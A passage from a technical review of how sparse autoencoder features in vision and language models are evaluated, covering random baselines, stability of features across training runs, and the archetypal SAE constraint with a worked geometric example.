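An interpretability score should fall when a random SAE replaces the trained one. Klotz and colleagues tested this on CLIP with an untrained SAE and with purely random activations. Their matching scores fell clearly in both cases, and the TAPAScore fell almost to zero, but the average monosemanticity score changed little. Another measure, which compares each image's neighbours before and after encoding, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

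The result for the monosemanticity score is a serious problem for using it to compare whole SAEs. This result may be partly due to the encoder already placing similar images close together, so even a random direction tends to select images that resemble one another. Klotz and colleagues point out that the score was meant for single features, and its agreement with human judgements still supports using it to find the most coherent ones.

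Another test, randomising the network itself, shows whether features reflect what the network learned or only patterns in its input. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) report in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that features from trained and random language models get similar automated scores. Bricken and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion after shuffling their model's weights, but they relied on their own reading of the features. If a random language model can produce features that score well, a high AIS is weak evidence about what a trained model has learned.

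The same problem could arise with images, because a random image encoder would still respond differently to blue and green patches, and an SAE might find colour features in it. Klotz and colleagues randomised only the SAE and its activations, not the encoder, so their results don't rule this out for CLIP and DINOv2. Korznikov and colleagues also compare SAEs with random baselines. They found that SAEs recovered 9% of the true features, but they used artificial data for this test, so it doesn't show whether SAEs work better on images or language.

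### Do separate runs find the same features?

A feature that appears in only one training run may reflect that run more than the network. According to a paper by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, cited by Chiaburu and colleagues, language-model SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that in SigLIP2, an image-text encoder, the few hundred most heavily used features recurred from run to run, but most of the dictionary did not. Features therefore vary between runs in both fields, but the two results use different measures, so they can't show where the problem is worse.

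Thomas Fel, Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues developed the archetypal SAE in 2025 to make dictionaries for large vision models more stable. It introduced the constraint that Fel and colleagues later placed on their DINOv2 dictionary, which makes every direction an average of real activations:

$$d_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i, \qquad w_{ji} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i w_{ji} = 1$$

For example, suppose all activations are vectors of length one at angles between 20° and 70°, and a TopK SAE has two features, which can both be active. Directions at 0° and 90° reconstruct every activation exactly, but so do 10° and 80°, and different runs may learn different pairs. An archetypal SAE cannot use a direction outside the range of the data, so to reconstruct every activation it must use 20° and 70° in every run.

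The DINOv2 dictionary showed that the constraint does not necessarily ruin the reconstruction. But some of the stability comes from narrowing the choice of directions, so the stability is not independent evidence that the features match the concepts the network uses. In the example, 20° and 70° may just be the directions of the most extreme activations in the data.

A test from the archetypal SAE paper addresses that question more directly by using images whose contents are known. As Klotz and colleagues describe it, researchers paste separate objects into a single image and check whether each type of object has its own feature. Klotz and colleagues note that these collages are visually much simpler than real scenes, which limits what the test can show about large dictionaries.
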